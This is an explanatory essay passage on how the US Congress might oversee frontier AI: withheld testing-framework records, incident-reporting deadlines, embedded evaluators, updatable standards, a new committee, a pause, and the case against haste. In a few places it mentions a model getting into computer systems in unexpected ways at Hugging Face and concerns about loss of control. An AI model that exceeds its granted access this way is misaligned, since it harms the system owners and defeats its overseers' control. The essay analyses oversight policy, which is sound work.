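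The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known website Bot Mutiny, summarizes the government's letter of 30 October. The government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Most of the other records are emails telling developers which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government claimed that disclosing the classified material could gravely damage national security. By early November no court appeared to have ruled on its reasons.

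That claim fits poorly with a White House spokesperson's earlier comment on the lawsuit that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Some of the material may be classified and some not.

There is a reasonable case for some of the secrecy, because if China knew which attacks the NSA tests for, it would also know which ones the NSA might miss. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government has no real safety standard to hide, because nobody knows enough to write one yet, and that the reviews mainly give officials a head start on new hacking abilities. But the concern about China only supports keeping the tests secret. The administration could still say which companies take part, what they agree to and what happens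 after an alarming result without helping hackers.

Congress has a stronger right to the seven pages than Protect Democracy does. The Freedom of Information Act gives no authority to withhold information from Congress, although the executive branch applies this only to committees, not to individual members. The senators who wrote in August were in the minority. Starting in January, a Democratic chair can request the pages on behalf of a committee and seek a subpoena if refused, though the president could still claim executive privilege.

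### Compulsory incident reports

Warner's bill would require frontier developers to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called in September for national rules that include compulsory reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

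OpenAI emailed the Australian government 29 days after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. If Warner's 30-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a developer could take as long as OpenAI did and still comply. If California's 15-day limit had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to send the email two weeks earlier.

The main objection to a short reporting deadline is that a developer can report only what it has found, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to find this incident. A short deadline also produces mistakes. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was wrong, and an official report filed at that point would have repeated the error. Letting companies correct a report later is a better response to this problem than letting them wait until they are sure.

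A new group in the House could follow up such reports. In November, members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues say it plans to act as a rapid-response body, using members' contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong and brief Congress. The caucus had the advantage of needing no law to get started. But it is informal and has no power to compel anyone, so it will learn only what its contacts at a developer are willing to say.

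### Continuous independent evaluation

Warner's bill would give his board at least 45 days with a model before release. Like the review under the June order, the board's review would miss models that a company uses only internally. The embedded evaluators whom Marius Hobbhahn proposed to the Senate would see such models throughout their development. They could also help detect incidents sooner, because they could look through the logs themselves.

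In the accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September, developers voluntarily promised internal controls and outside auditors. On 3 December they told the administration that they would hire an auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. If the companies meet these dates, they will have moved faster than Congress could by passing a statute. But a company that misses them faces no penalty, and CNA mentions no duty to show Congress what the auditors find.

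The objection to this kind of evaluation is that the evaluator depends on the company it evaluates, as METR did at OpenAI. An auditor that the company pays and can replace has more to lose by being difficult. A statute could set the terms of access and require evaluators to send serious findings to a congressional committee, in secret if necessary. Companies would probably resist the reporting requirement because members of Congress sometimes leak information.

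### Standards an agency can update

Congress often writes a general duty into law and leaves the details to an agency, which can change them without a new statute. This approach addresses the factor of eight. Lehane asked for regulation that "can evolve as the technology does", and Warner's board would set and could revise enforceable technical standards and security controls.

Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". His concern about power is reasonable, because officials who can rewrite a standard every few months can also use it to favor one developer. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that easy to imagine. Requiring a judge to approve an order to block a model would protect companies from such favoritism, though going to court also takes time.

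Agencies are also slower than their supporters suggest. A new federal rule usually requires a published draft and public comment, and often takes more than a year, during which the horizon would again grow eightfold. An agency may also not want to act. CAISI already had the expertise to assess models, but its superiors told it to stop publishing. Congress could set a deadline for the agency to review each standard and specify what applies if the agency misses it.

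### A new committee

Several Democrats want a single committee in Congress to handle AI, which is now spread across many. Hickenlooper asked for a select committee, which Congress sets up for a particular purpose and usually for a limited time. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint committee, with members from both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, combines the two. It bases its case for the committee on automated AI research, which it describes as a danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The Senate could also create a permanent AI committee.

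A committee with its own staff would shorten the delay between a disclosure and a hearing, because nobody would have to argue about which committee had jurisdiction. It could also learn enough about internal models to ask about them before an incident. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party offers some support for this. In June 2025 it learned more from witnesses about automated AI research than the Senate Judiciary subcommittee had in May 2023.

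But that committee can't send bills to the House floor, and a select committee on AI might not be able to either. Its members could become experts but would still have to persuade the same committee chairs as everyone else, and those chairs are the main obstacle. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labor committee, didn't immediately endorse the idea. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel. Schumer, who beat Van Hollen for the leadership of the Senate Democrats on 1 December, has not said what he thinks of the idea.

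*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts instead, and points to the 9/11 Commission as an example. A commission avoids the fight over committee territory, but it isn't quick. The 9/11 Commission reported 20 months after Congress created it, and a measure that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. Baird partly addresses the delay by asking Congress to require independent reviewers inside the companies immediately.

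### A pause

All of these proposals try to make Congress faster or better informed, whereas a pause would slow the development of the models. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws.

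In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei urged developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. A joint slowdown would not require a halt, and none of the three men stopped building models. In a poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

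Congress would have to pass a compulsory pause before it could make up for slow lawmaking, and a law that halts a whole industry is harder to pass than one that requires incident reports. A pause would also make the problem of unreleased models most severe, because the government would have to find out whether a company was secretly training one. And a pause that binds only American developers would let Chinese developers catch up, which even many worried members don't want. Supporters could reply that the United States is ahead and could give up some of its lead, but whether it could depends on how long the pause lasts.

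### The argument against haste

House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the greater danger is Congress moving too quickly. In September he said that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that lawmakers should treat AI as they treated earlier technologies. After meeting Trump and the AI executives on 29 September, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill. Cruz said the same day that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

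The argument is better than its critics admit. Laws are hard to repeal, and lawmakers who write one in a panic tend to write about the last incident and may fail to cover even that. If Congress had rushed the Kill Switch Act through in July, for example, the act's exception for structured testing might have kept it from covering the attack on Hugging Face. Warner's attempt to pass an unnumbered bill without a committee vote also deserved some suspicion.

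Johnson's version assumes that any quick rule would slow American developers, but a duty to report incidents takes up very little of a company's time. He also set no date by which Congress would have deliberated enough. Members had been hearing about loss of control for more than three years, so a law in 2027 would hardly be hasty. Cruz's objection to closed lawmaking also applies to his own talks with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which had produced no public text when he objected.

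Congress could partly address Johnson's concern by starting with narrow duties that expire on a set date. A reporting law that lapsed after two years would force members to reconsider it, with two years of incident reports to draw on. But developers' lobbyists would also get a second chance to defeat it.
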